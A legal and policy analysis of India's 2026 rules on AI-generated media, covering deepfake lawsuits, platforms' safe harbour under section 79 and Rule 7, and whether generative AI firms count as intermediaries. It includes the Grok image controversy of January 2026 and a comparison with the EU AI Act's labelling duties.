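The petitioners got part of what they wanted, since the 2026 rules regulate synthetic media and MeitY had stressed labelling in its report to the court. The litigation may have hurried MeitY, but the ministry had already demanded labels in its March 2024 advisory. The court has not ordered the general block on deepfake apps that Sharma sought.

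### Who can use the courts

Sharma had more success with his own suit. In November 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered YouTube to remove deepfakes of him and said people should not have to go to court for this (Storyboard18, *Delhi High Court says users shouldn’t have to approach courts over deepfakes*, 2025). In September 2026 he won a permanent injunction (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*).

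Most plaintiffs in reported cases are similarly well known. The actor Vijay Deverakonda won an order from the Delhi High Court in October 2026 (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*, 2026). In November the actress Kriti Sanon won an order covering unauthorised merchandise and sexually explicit AI content (Deccan Chronicle, *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon’s Personality Rights*, 2026). Press coverage exaggerates the share of famous plaintiffs, because reporters follow actors and may never hear of a student's suit.

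Cost is one obvious reason for the pattern. Tharoor's order lists nine lawyers on his side, including a senior advocate. The law on personality rights also favours famous people. Justice Pushkarna wrote that Tharoor was a "recognised public figure and accordingly" had these rights, so it is less clear what a shopkeeper could claim. In defamation, though, a private person who can afford to sue should find it easier than a politician to win an interim order.

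In February 2026, Harpreet Kaur tried a shorter route by filing a writ petition over a video that she said falsely implicated her. In *Harpreet Kaur versus Union of India and Ors* (2026), Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court held that a writ court is not suited to resolving disputed facts. He told her to bring a civil suit against the channel and use the IT Rules for her complaint against the authorities. The video was not said to be a deepfake, but many deepfake victims would face the same obstacle.

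Ordinary people sometimes get quick help from the courts. In September 2026 a woman complained that activists of the Cockroach Janta Party had circulated an explicit AI-made image of her with Prime Minister Modi. The Delhi High Court agreed to an urgent hearing, ordered the image's removal and told the police to protect her, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC issues notice to Dipke, others over 'AI-morphed photo' of woman* (2026). But the headline of Jha's *Matter not of one lady but about PM* comes from a remark that the case concerned the Prime Minister rather than one woman. It is hard to know whether the court would have acted as fast if the image had not shown Modi.

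Some celebrity suits also protect other people. Trehan's order helped patients who might have believed the fake cures, and removing a fake investment tip helps potential victims more than the star in the deepfake. For a private person in a sexual deepfake, the two-hour complaint is usually the better first step, because it is free and doesn't require a lawyer. Its main drawbacks compared with a court order are that it doesn't reveal the uploader's identity or trigger a search for identical copies. MeitY could fix the second by extending Rule 4(4) to sexual images that a platform removes after a victim's complaint.

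## Loss of safe harbour as a penalty

The only sanction behind most of the duties MeitY places on platforms, from labels to three-hour removals, is the loss of safe harbour under Rule 7 of the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (Indian Kanoon, 2021). Rule 7 makes a platform that breaks the rules "liable for punishment under any law" but sets no fine, so the sanction has no effect until somebody brings a case.

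Suppose a platform leaves a deepfake of a banker online for two days after a police notice, and an investor who lost 200,000 rupees to the scam sues it. The safe harbour in section 79 would normally defeat the claim, but the investor can argue that the platform lost that protection by missing the three-hour deadline. If the judge agrees, the platform has to defend the claim on its merits. It could still win, for example by showing that the investor paid before the notice arrived, so the delay caused none of the loss.

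Section 45 of the IT Act sets a general penalty for breaches of rules that carry no penalty of their own. Since 2023 the maximum has been 100,000 rupees, plus up to 1 million rupees in compensation from a company. Whether section 45 covers due diligence failures is arguable, because Rule 7 already attaches a consequence to them, the loss of safe harbour. Even if it does, these sums are very small for a large platform.

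### The dispute over Twitter's status

The clearest attempt to use Rule 7 came in 2021, against Twitter (now X). The IT Rules gave large platforms until late May to appoint the three officers that Rule 4 requires, and Twitter missed the deadline. In June it appointed an interim officer who was not an employee and who resigned within weeks, according to JURIST's *India government* (2021). The IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, listed the company's failures in a series of tweets, and Global Voices' *Social media companies could be liable for user generated content in India* (2021) dates Twitter's loss of safe harbour to 16 June.

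A lawyer, Amit Acharya, petitioned the Delhi High Court over the missing officers. In its reply on 5 July, MeitY cited Rule 7 and wrote that breaking the rules "results in" section 79(1) not applying, The Leaflet reported. News organisations disagreed about the effect. Agarwal (2021), in *Twitter Stripped Of Safe Harbour Immunity Under IT Act*, reported that Twitter no longer had immunity, which would mean people could already sue it over its users' posts. The fact-checking site BOOM reported that Twitter still had immunity but would lose it unless it complied immediately.

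Justice Rekha Palli did not settle the matter. At a hearing on 8 July, she said the court had granted Twitter no protection and the government was free to act, according to an IANS report in India Tribune. Twitter's lawyer said the company was not asking for protection and accepted that an intermediary loses its exemption if it does not comply. Twitter promised to fill the posts within eight weeks. On 10 August the government told the court that Twitter had permanently filled all three posts and was "prima facie" in compliance, according to The Tribune's *Twitter 'prima facie' in compliance with new IT Rules*.

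Twitter thus appointed the officers MeitY required about eleven weeks after the deadline, and MeitY had to file only one affidavit to back its threat. But no court finally decided whether Twitter had lacked safe harbour in the meantime, as ThePrint's *Rana Ayyub, X Corp & the battle for safe harbour* (2026) notes.

### Who decides

An affidavit is only one party's argument. Neither section 79 nor Rule 7 gives officials the power to withdraw safe harbour, and Rule 4 requires that a large platform have a chance to be heard before anyone imposes liability on it under the Act or the rules. The judge in each case therefore decides whether the platform met the conditions, and two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform.

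Officials have sometimes spoken as if they could decide whether a platform loses safe harbour. In August 2026, Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* quoted a source as saying the government had made clear to Meta that safe harbour "is not applicable", because the company selects who receives content. The next month, government sources were more careful, telling the news agency PTI that they believed Meta had no immunity but that the courts would decide, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta not a simple intermediary but a service provider* (2026).

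### One post or the whole service

Section 79(3)(b) concerns a failure to remove "that material", which suggests that a platform loses protection for the post it left up and keeps it for everything else. Rule 7 has no such limit. It withdraws section 79(1) protection from "such intermediary", so on a literal reading one late removal would expose the company to liability for every post on its service.

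A literal reading would leave large platforms with no protection. Facebook and Instagram were receiving about 1,200 orders a day in mid-2026, so Meta would miss about one deadline a day even if it met 99.9 per cent of them. A court would more plausibly limit the loss of protection to what the failure affected. Twitter's failure to appoint officers affected its whole service, so it could have lost protection for the whole service until it appointed them. A late removal affects one post, so the platform would lose protection only for that post.

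The ministry may take a broader view. Narula and Bajaj (2026) write in *Regulating synthetically generated information* that MeitY has clarified that the rules apply "platform-wide, and not per post", and that this could lead platforms to delete doubtful material. They don't quote the ministry, which may only have meant that platforms need systems covering everything they host. A platform is unlikely to lose safe harbour over one labelling mistake, because Rule 4(1A) depends on what the platform did "knowingly".

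### Prosecuting local staff

Police in India can summon a platform's employees long before a court rules on safe harbour. On 15 June 2021, police in Ghaziabad, Uttar Pradesh, opened a case against Twitter, its Indian subsidiary, journalists and politicians over a video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man. They then issued a notice ordering the subsidiary's managing director, Manish Maheshwari, to appear in person. The Karnataka High Court quashed the notice on 23 July and called it an "arm-twisting method", according to The Wire's *'Arm-Twisting': Karnataka HC Quashes UP Police Notice*. The police had not disputed that the subsidiary had no control over what people posted, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka HC quashes UP police notice to Twitter India MD Manish Maheshwari*.

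A chief compliance officer can't rely on that defence. A paper from IIPA, a public administration institute in Delhi, describes the officer as criminally liable for non-compliance, which slightly overstates the rule. Rule 4 makes the officer liable in proceedings over users' content if the officer failed to ensure the platform exercised due diligence, so somebody still has to prove an offence or a civil wrong.

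When Twitter resisted blocking orders under section 69A, MeitY threatened to remove its safe harbour and prosecute its compliance officer. Twitter challenged the orders and lost in 2023. The Karnataka High Court made it pay 5 million rupees, according to JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023), but this was not a penalty under Rule 7.

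In 2026, police in Hyderabad named the head of Google India as a co-accused alongside alleged fraudsters, according to The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026). Complainants said they had lost more than 4.8 million rupees through fake investment apps. Such a case may well collapse, but while it lasts the accused has to hire lawyers and perhaps surrender a passport. Local managers therefore have a strong reason to want disputed posts removed.

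### Threats without rulings

No court appears to have removed a platform's safe harbour over synthetic media. The Bombay High Court came close in an order for the actress Preity Zinta, which said that platforms cannot claim to be mere passive conduits but only required them to take down the specified deepfakes (Bar & Bench, *Relief to Preity Zinta as Bombay High Court orders takedown*). In August 2026 the same court directed X, Meta and Google to remove deepfakes of the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari (Deccan Chronicle, *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes*, 2026). Claimants in these cases mainly want the video removed, so once the platform complies, the judge has little reason to ask whether it lost its safe harbour.

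The government made a more direct argument in a 2026 Delhi High Court case that did not concern synthetic media. It wrote that X was "liable to lose" protection because the company had left up six posts that the journalist Rana Ayyub published between 2013 and 2017, despite police notices and a magistrate's order. X replied that Ayyub, who was a party to the case, should remove the posts, or else the government should use section 69A. A senior MeitY official told ThePrint that the ministry would wait to see what X did and then decide. The official treated the loss of protection as a future step, but under the government's own reading of section 79(3)(b) it had already happened.

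In August 2026 a parliamentary committee even threatened Meta over a removal. Facebook had blocked a video by Prime Minister Modi about leaked exam papers for five or six hours. According to *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi's Facebook post* (Singh, 2026), users saw a notice that cited a legal request, while Meta blamed a technical error. The committee gave Mark Zuckerberg three days to apologise or face withdrawal of immunity under section 79(3), and its chair, the BJP MP Nishikant Dubey, promised "a flood of FIRs" (police cases). The committee can only recommend action, and section 79(3) doesn't fit the complaint because it concerns platforms that assist an unlawful act or fail to remove unlawful material.

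### A worked example of the incentive

Safe harbour affects lawful speech mainly through how platforms handle doubtful posts. Suppose keeping a post earns a platform 2 rupees in advertising, and being held liable for it would cost 100 rupees. If *p* is the chance that the post is unlawful, keeping it is worth 2 − 100*p* rupees on average, while removing it earns and costs nothing. The platform therefore removes any post with more than a 2 per cent chance of being unlawful.

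If a platform hosts 10,000 posts, each with a 3 per cent chance of being unlawful, keeping them all would earn 20,000 rupees and cost 30,000 in liability. The platform therefore deletes them all, removing about 300 unlawful posts and about 9,700 lawful ones.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wrongful removal costs the platform *w* rupees, the threshold becomes (2 + *w*) / (100 + *w*).

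| Assumption | Platform removes a post if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds |
|---|---|
| Liability costs 100 rupees | 2% |
| Only 1 unlawful post in 20 ever leads to liability | 40% |
| Liability costs 10,000 rupees because the platform loses protection for its whole service | 0.02% |
| Liability costs 100 rupees and wrongful removal costs 10 | 10.9% |
| Liability costs 100 rupees and wrongful removal costs 96 | 50% |

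Because the law is unsettled, a company that expects few lawsuits can keep almost everything up, while one whose lawyers fear losing safe harbour for the whole service deletes posts at the slightest doubt.

The example also helps to explain why platforms check so little. Under the original assumptions, even a perfect review is worth less than 2 rupees a post. If the chance that a post is unlawful is above 2 per cent, the platform would have deleted it anyway, so the review can save only the 2 rupees of advertising revenue. If the chance is below 2 per cent, the review avoids a 100-rupee loss in fewer than one case in 50. With a 96-rupee penalty for wrongful removal, reviewing a post that is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful would be worth 49 rupees.

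Real platforms don't know these probabilities, and they have other reasons to keep or delete posts, such as losing users when a service is full of scams. Meta's 5.44 million restrictions don't test the model, because Rule 4(4) required the company to look for copies. The Modi episode suggests that platforms can wrongly remove posts with little consequence only when the user is unimportant.

### Is it a good penalty?

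The best argument for Rule 7 is that a platform's exposure grows with the harm. A platform that ignores a notice about a scam advertisement may face claims from hundreds of investors, while one that forgets to label a harmless video faces none. Rule 7 sets no maximum fine that a rich company could treat as a cost of doing business. The government needs no new regulator, and the platform can contest everything in an ordinary court. Firstpost's *IT Rules 2021 explained*, published when the rules were new, said that a platform was unlikely to be banned for non-compliance and that its exposure came from users' unlawful posts.

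However, this only works if victims sue, and most people can't afford to. The penalty is also probably too weak to enforce duties such as labelling, because a breach may injure nobody. MeitY can't easily fill the gap, since it told Parliament in 2022 that it relies on users to report failures and does not track compliance itself (Rajya Sabha, 2022). When the legality of a post is doubtful, as it can be with satire, Rule 7 is probably too strong, because keeping the post up earns the platform a few rupees of advertising and exposes it to an uncertain and possibly enormous loss.

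The government's preliminary plan to end blanket protection for platforms that rank posts would worsen the second problem. It would also weaken the reason to comply, since due diligence does little to help a platform in court if it has no safe harbour to lose. In *Social media users also need a safe harbour* (2026), the BJP politician Sahasrabuddhe argues that the immunity should be narrower because Parliament designed it for passive bulletin boards. This is a fair point about recommendations, and Parliament could address it by making platforms liable for what they promote while still protecting them for what they only host.

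### Fines, audits and penalties for wrongful removal

Fines could depend on the breach instead of on whether a victim sues. Parliament has already taken this approach in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, which allows penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees and requires the board that imposes them to consider the gravity, duration and repetition of the breach. A similar scale for synthetic media could set a small fine for careless labelling, a larger one for having no labelling system, and the largest for defying a court. Regulators in some other countries can already fine companies for breaching such duties. The difficulty in India is who would impose the fines. Many disputed posts criticise the government, so a body that answers to MeitY would be a poor choice, and an independent body would need a new Act and a right of appeal.

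Independent audits would address the lack of information. An auditor could sample posts that a platform kept, labelled and removed, and publish how often the platform was too strict and how often it was too lax. Auditors could not restore posts, and those paid by the platform may be lenient. But a regulator could use the results to fine a platform for a persistently high error rate instead of for a single post, which would make each doubtful decision less risky.

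Even a small penalty for wrongful removal would directly reduce the tilt. In the example, a penalty of 10 rupees raises the threshold from 2 to nearly 11 per cent. The penalty would need two exceptions. If a platform obeys a baseless government notice within three hours, the agency that sent the notice should pay instead. Removals after complaints about fake nudes should be exempt, so that platforms don't hesitate for fear of a fine.

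## Duties of companies that build or deploy generative AI

The 2026 rules set out the duties of generative AI companies as conditions of safe harbour. A social network has safe harbour because it hosts other people's posts, but a company whose software generates the picture itself may never have had it. If so, the threat of losing it would not work on that company.

### Whether an image generator is an intermediary

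Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his neighbour to an image generator, types "make him accept a bribe in a car park", and receives a realistic picture. If the neighbour sues the company behind the generator, its protection depends on whether it fits the definition of an intermediary in section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act and whether it meets the conditions in section 79(2). Lawyers sometimes merge these two tests. Chandan, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, write that an AI platform may be an intermediary, depending on its use, if it meets the section 79 test, though strictly a company can meet the definition and still fail the conditions.

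The definition of an intermediary covers anyone who provides "any service" with respect to another person's record. The company receives the man's photograph and prompt on his behalf, so it is probably an intermediary for those. That is harder to say of the bribery picture, which did not exist until the company's model made it. Section 79(1) raises the same difficulty because it protects only "third party information". The company would have to argue that the picture is the man's information because he asked for it and supplied the face. Chambers' *Concerns mount around AI guardrails as Grok goes on an undressing spree* treats this as an open question for the chatbot Grok.

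Even if the picture is the man's, the company must still satisfy clause (a) or (b) of section 79(2). Clause (a) does not cover the company, because a generator does more than provide access to a communication system. Two of clause (b)'s conditions are fairly easy to meet, since the man started the transmission and the picture went back to him. The third is harder, because it forbids the company to select or modify the information. The man supplied a photograph and nine words, and the model supplied the car, the envelope of cash and the look on his neighbour's face. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Section 79 Safe Harbour and AI Platforms* treats whether this is "selection" or "modification" as the defining question.

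A company could reply that a machine following instructions does not select anything. Its best precedent is probably *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), in which the Delhi High Court accepted that a site could automatically reformat users' videos and add advertisements without modifying their content. But those videos were still recognisably the users' own. In *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), the same court held that an online marketplace taking an active part in sales could forfeit its immunity. A larger bench rejected that distinction between active and passive intermediaries in 2020, so a court would have to rely on the wording of clause (b). The argument will probably fail for a company that generates a whole scene from a sentence.

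Other functions of the same product are closer to ordinary hosting. A chatbot that finds a news article and links to it works much like a search engine, which is listed in the definition. A gallery where users store their finished pictures is a kind of web hosting. One company can therefore be an intermediary when it stores the bribery picture but not when it generates the picture.

### The government's answers

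In November 2025 MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a non-binding document by an expert committee. The committee recommended amending the law to settle how AI systems are classified, who is liable for them, and whether safe harbour covers them, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The law firm thought it "questionable" whether the current definition of an intermediary covers models that generate data from prompts. Creative First, a website about the creative industries, adds that the proposal also concerns systems that produce data without a prompt or keep learning after release. Users have an even weaker claim to have authored the output of those systems.

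MeitY's 2026 rules did not settle whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, are intermediaries. That July, Manish Tewari, an opposition member of the Lok Sabha, asked whether they were and whether the government would issue guidelines separating systems that help people reach third-party content from those that generate content independently. On 29 July, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied in writing that a system's status depended on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, as quoted in ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He added that the IT Act was technology-neutral.

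This is legally correct because the definition applies to each record separately, but it is little help to a company that needs to know which functions count. Prasada did not commit the government to the guidelines Tewari had asked about. He then listed intermediaries' duties on AI content and warned that those who neglect them lose their exemption, but he did not say whether a chatbot company has that exemption.

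### Duties tied to a protection that may not exist

Rule 3(3), which contains the duties on labels and prohibited SGI, applies to an "intermediary" that offers tools for making synthetic media. MeitY evidently assumed that toolmakers are intermediaries, but a rule cannot widen the Act's definition of the term. A company that generates pictures could be in any of three legal positions.

| Legal position | Do the SGI duties apply? | Cost of breaking them |
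|---|---|---|
| Not an intermediary | No | None under the IT Rules |
| Intermediary, but its output falls outside section 79 | Yes | Little, since it had no protection for that output |
| Intermediary with safe harbour for its output | Yes | Loss of that protection |

The middle position may well be the most common. A company in this position receives prompts on users' behalf, so the rules bind it, but its model generates the output, so section 79 does not protect it. If it omits a label, it has no protection to lose under Rule 7, and only the small general penalty in section 45 of the IT Act might apply.

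A company without safe harbour is subject to the ordinary law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists consumer protection law, the IT Act and general criminal law among the laws that can apply to deepfakes and misleading AI content. If a man uses a company's tool to make a fake picture of his neighbour, the neighbour can sue the company for defamation without first showing that it missed a deadline. He might still lose, because the company sent the picture only to the man who ordered it, who knows it is false, and the damage comes when that man posts it. If a chatbot falsely tells a patient that a named doctor has lost her licence, the doctor may have a stronger claim, because the patient may well believe it. Yet the rules on synthetically generated information (SGI) do not cover text, which is perhaps the output that exposes the company to the most liability.

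A company might want to deny being an intermediary when MeitY complains about a label but claim to be one when someone sues over the same picture. A court is unlikely to accept both positions. Most large companies will probably comply anyway, since labels cost little and a record of filtering is useful evidence of care under any law. But filtering can weaken a company's claim to be an intermediary, because a company that closely shapes every output looks even less like a carrier of other people's information. Rule 2(1B) covers only removals, so it doesn't help a company defend what its model produced.

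### What the rules ask of a toolmaker

If the rules do bind the company in the example, its duties start before the man types anything. Like every intermediary, it must remind users at least every three months that they can lose access for breaking its terms. A company that offers SGI tools must also warn them that misuse may lead to punishment under criminal and child protection laws, removal of the file, loss of the account, disclosure of their identity to the victim and a report to the authorities. The duty to report certain offences already existed, as Nishith Desai Associates point out, but MeitY added the duty to tell users about it.

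The company must also take reasonable technical measures to stop prohibited synthetically generated information (SGI). It can check the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. These checks work fairly well for sexual images, since software can recognise a request to undress someone and nudity in the result. They work badly for deception. If a picture shows a neighbour taking a bribe, no filter can determine whether the neighbour really took one or agreed to play a corrupt official in a comedy sketch. Refusing every request to alter a photograph of a real person would also block harmless uses, such as a birthday card showing the user's brother on the moon. For pictures like these, a clear label and a quick response to complaints may be all that the "reasonable" standard can require.

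Lawful output must carry the label and the embedded marker, and the company must not let users remove either. MeitY gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" buttons as examples of prohibited features. The ban could affect revenue, because some generators have offered paying customers downloads without the visible mark. Where that mark also serves as the SGI label, a company can no longer sell its removal in India.

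If someone complains about a synthetic picture, the company must act against the picture and perhaps the user's account. According to Vikaspedia, it must preserve logs and other evidence when it suspends a user, and it discloses a user's identity only where the law requires it and with due process. The warning to users is worded more bluntly, but complainants should not expect the company to simply send them the user's name.

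### Five ways to offer a model

The duties fit a company that runs its own model behind its own app, because it sees each prompt, makes each file and knows each account. Such a company can avoid the heavier rules for large platforms, whatever its size, because those rules apply only to social media services, whose main purpose is to let users interact with each other. A chatbot with 50 million Indian users may not count as one, so it may not have to appoint a compliance officer in India or ask uploaders for declarations. A video generator with a public feed and followers would probably have to do both once it passed five million users.

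Many businesses instead rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to another company's. Suppose a greeting-card firm in Jaipur uses a foreign developer's image model this way. Both companies arguably offer a resource that lets people create SGI, so Rule 3(3) could cover both, and MeitY's FAQ does not appear to address APIs. It would be sensible for the developer to filter requests and embed the marker, and for the card firm to warn its customers and suspend those who misuse the app. But if the firm's software strips the metadata when it adds a verse to the picture, the firm may be suppressing a marker it didn't create. The developer doesn't know who the customers are. It can cut off the card firm, but that would punish every customer for one customer's misuse.

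A commentary on Mondaq argues that safe harbour was designed for passive hosting and did not anticipate platforms that deploy their own generative systems. A card firm that sends a customer's words to another company and passes back the picture it generates could reply that it has no such system, so it may have a better claim to safe harbour than that company. But a court might ask why the firm should be treated as a mere conduit for a product that carries its own brand.

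When a person runs an open-weight model at home, nobody is in a position to perform the duties. The user isn't an intermediary, because the only records on the computer are the user's own. The developer published the weights, perhaps two years earlier in another country, and receives no prompts. A website that hosts the weights is an intermediary for that file, but the file isn't synthetic media and needs no label. MeitY could argue that the developer still "offers a computer resource", because the IT Act's definition of that term includes software. Even then, the developer could at most ship the model with code that adds a marker, which a user can delete. The rules apply to this material only when someone uploads it to a large platform, where the check depends on an honest declaration or a good detector.

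A cloud host that only rents out computers does not compose content, so it has a strong claim to safe harbour. But Rule 3(3) may cover cloud storage, and if it does, a host that took the labelling duty literally would have to inspect its customers' files, including hospital scans and unreleased films. A court could avoid that result by treating contract terms and prompt action on notices as the reasonable measures for a host. A cloud company that offers ready-made models is in a different position because it resembles an API developer.

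The fifth case is a four-person start-up in Pune that uses an open-weight model to dub training videos into Marathi in the speaker's own cloned voice. Rule 3(3) has no exemption for small companies. The start-up can easily mark its files, because free software supports the C2PA standard and a spoken notice takes seconds to add. Checking that the speaker agreed to the cloning is harder, and there is no ready-made tool for detecting a deceptive dub in Marathi. If the start-up also hosts the finished videos on public pages, it needs someone on duty at all hours to meet the two-hour and three-hour deadlines. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least four full-time employees, which would double the company's staff. It could avoid most of this burden by sending each video straight to the customer and hosting nothing, but then it could not delete a harmful dub after a complaint.

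### Ten days to comply

Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) called the period before the rules took effect a "narrow ten-day compliance window". Nishith Desai Associates expected practical difficulties because companies had to change their systems, rewrite policies and train moderators. Some industry bodies asked MeitY for consultations on the shorter deadlines, but none appears to have published an estimate of compliance costs, which makes their complaint hard to weigh.

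Toolmakers had nearly four months to prepare for labels and embedded identifiers, which were in the October 2025 draft, but only ten days for the list of prohibited SGI. A company can add a warning to its terms in a day, but building and testing a filter for forged certificates or fabricated riots takes far longer. Large AI companies already ran filters against sexual images of children and could extend them. A phased start, with the duties on labels and sexual images first and the rest some months later, would have done victims little harm.

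### Grok in January 2026

MeitY had already confronted a generative AI company seven weeks before the rules took effect. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned X, and people could use it within X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok to turn photographs women had posted into sexualised pictures, and Grok's account published the results in reply. Some of the pictures showed children. Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* says Grok's integration with X and a "spicy mode" introduced in 2025 made such images easier to create and spread. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of the upper house, called the pictures a breach of women's privacy and "criminal".

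On 29 December MeitY sent all intermediaries an advisory telling them to review their moderation, as JurisHour reported. On 2 January it sent X's chief compliance officer in India a formal notice telling the company to remove the unlawful images without delay, suspend offending accounts and report back within 72 hours. It also demanded a technical review of how Grok processed prompts, handled images and applied its safeguards. Live Law's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) lists the provisions MeitY cited, including the 24-hour limit then in force for sexual content, the duty to use automated tools, and offences under the IT Act and child protection law. MeitY warned that X could lose its immunity and that its officers could face prosecution.

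The demand to remove images fitted the IT Rules as they stood, but the demand to audit the model fitted less well because no rule then in force dealt with how a generator should work. MeitY had to rely on the general duty to make reasonable efforts to keep prohibited content off the platform. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation argued the ministry had no power under the Act or the rules to issue general compliance directions.

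Musk answered on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (*Grok user making illegal content will suffer same consequence*, 2026). On that view, Grok is a tool like a camera and the user is the publisher, which is what a company seeking safe harbour would want a court to find. That view is hard to reconcile with Grok's account having posted the pictures. X had a narrower argument, that Grok's posts were arguably third-party information because xAI is a separate company, although a judge might not accept this when one company owns the other. xAI could not have made the same argument, but MeitY had not addressed the notice to xAI.

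X got a two-day extension and replied on 7 January. A senior official said the company insisted it was "in compliance" with Indian law and described its policies without giving specifics, according to *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026). MeitY found the reply inadequate and asked what X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat. On 11 January government sources said X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts (*X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026)). Sam (2026), in *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*, adds that X promised stronger safeguards. The admission and the figures come from officials' accounts, and neither side appears to have published the review of Grok.

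The notice clearly sped up the clean-up in India. Its effect on Grok itself is less clear, because xAI had restricted image generation by then under pressure from several countries. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and Britain opened an investigation. Sinha thought India's tone was milder than in earlier disputes and linked this to the risk of antagonising the Trump administration over a politically connected owner.

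X kept its safe harbour, and no court considered whether that protection covered Grok's pictures. Supreme Court Observer notes that this suited MeitY in one respect, since a judgment would have set a precedent for every other generative AI tool. X was also an unusually easy target for the ministry, because Grok was part of a large platform with a compliance officer in India and public posts that could be taken down. Tech Policy Press warns that stand-alone chatbots risk falling into a grey zone. If the same people had used a separate app and shared the pictures privately, the ministry would have had much less to act against. Rule 3(3) now requires services to take technical measures against non-consensual intimate images, but only if they count as intermediaries.

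The Internet Freedom Foundation proposed regulating the design of generative AI systems directly, with compulsory adversarial testing before release, provenance standards, and a power to order the deletion of models that prove fundamentally unsafe. Provenance markers would have done little for the women Grok undressed in pictures, since everyone could see that Grok had made them. Testing would have been more useful, because an afternoon of it should have been enough to find that the system would produce such pictures of strangers on request.

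### Plans for an AI law

A statute could remove the dilemma by placing the duties on any company that offers a generator to people in India, whether or not it is an intermediary, and by setting its own penalty. In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing law. By April 2026, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), officials expected a new inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, to press for a single legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including model developers and chatbot companies. On 9 July MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that consultations and drafting would begin (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

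Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* reports that the drafters are reviewing gaps in the IT Act, including liability for companies that develop advanced models and the regulation of synthetic media. The drafters will have to divide responsibility among the developer, the business that deploys the model and the user. One executive quoted in the article wants responsibility to be "proportionate and shared", but that does not settle who is liable when a customer of the Jaipur card firm uses a foreign developer's model to make a fake nude.

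On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

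## Labelling and provenance laws in the EU, China and the United States

The EU, China and California place labelling duties on companies that generate synthetic media, whether or not those companies are intermediaries, and let officials act on a breach without waiting for a victim to sue. India's drafters are considering both measures. The Kerala houseboat advertisement, in which an AI-generated woman welcomes guests aboard, would be subject to different rules in each place.

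### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on "providers", which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use one professionally. If the houseboat owner aims the advertisement at European tourists, the company behind the video generator is the provider and must embed a mark that software can read. The owner is the deployer and must tell viewers that the clip is artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the embedded mark doesn't fulfil the owner's duty, because people can't perceive it without special tools.

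The provider's duty covers text, pictures, sound and video, whether or not they are realistic, so a generated cartoon needs an embedded mark in the EU but nothing in India. In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) adds that a provider must make a means of detection available, so a watermark that only the company can read does not comply. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words, messages that only machines read, and intermediate files in film or game production.

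A deployer's duty to label applies mainly to deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. India's definition covers only people and events, so a flattering generated picture of a shoe probably needs no label there but could need one in the EU if it misleads buyers. The woman on the houseboat is a harder case because she doesn't exist. The Commission reads "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, which would cover her. That is a very broad reading, and a court could disagree because the guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

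The Commission also specifies who counts as the viewer, which India's rules don't. A deployer must consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the clip, including children and older people who may be easier to fool. It need not consider what strangers do with the clip later, so a studio that releases a war film is not responsible under Article 50 if someone reposts the missile scene during a border crisis. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, a notice at the start is not enough. India is still trying to settle this point through its pending amendment.

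Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as an automated storm warning. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

### Art and satire

Article 50 sets a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include a film with a digitally de-aged actor and a picture that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. Ordinary special effects usually need no disclosure, because audiences don't expect them to be real.

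The word "evidently" limits how much the lighter rule helps. The Commission interprets the word strictly, excluding anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. Some viewers would miss the joke in a realistic video of a chief minister opening a pothole as a swimming pool, so its maker might need the full label. The lighter rule therefore most helps the broadest satire, which was already the least likely to be mistaken for news.

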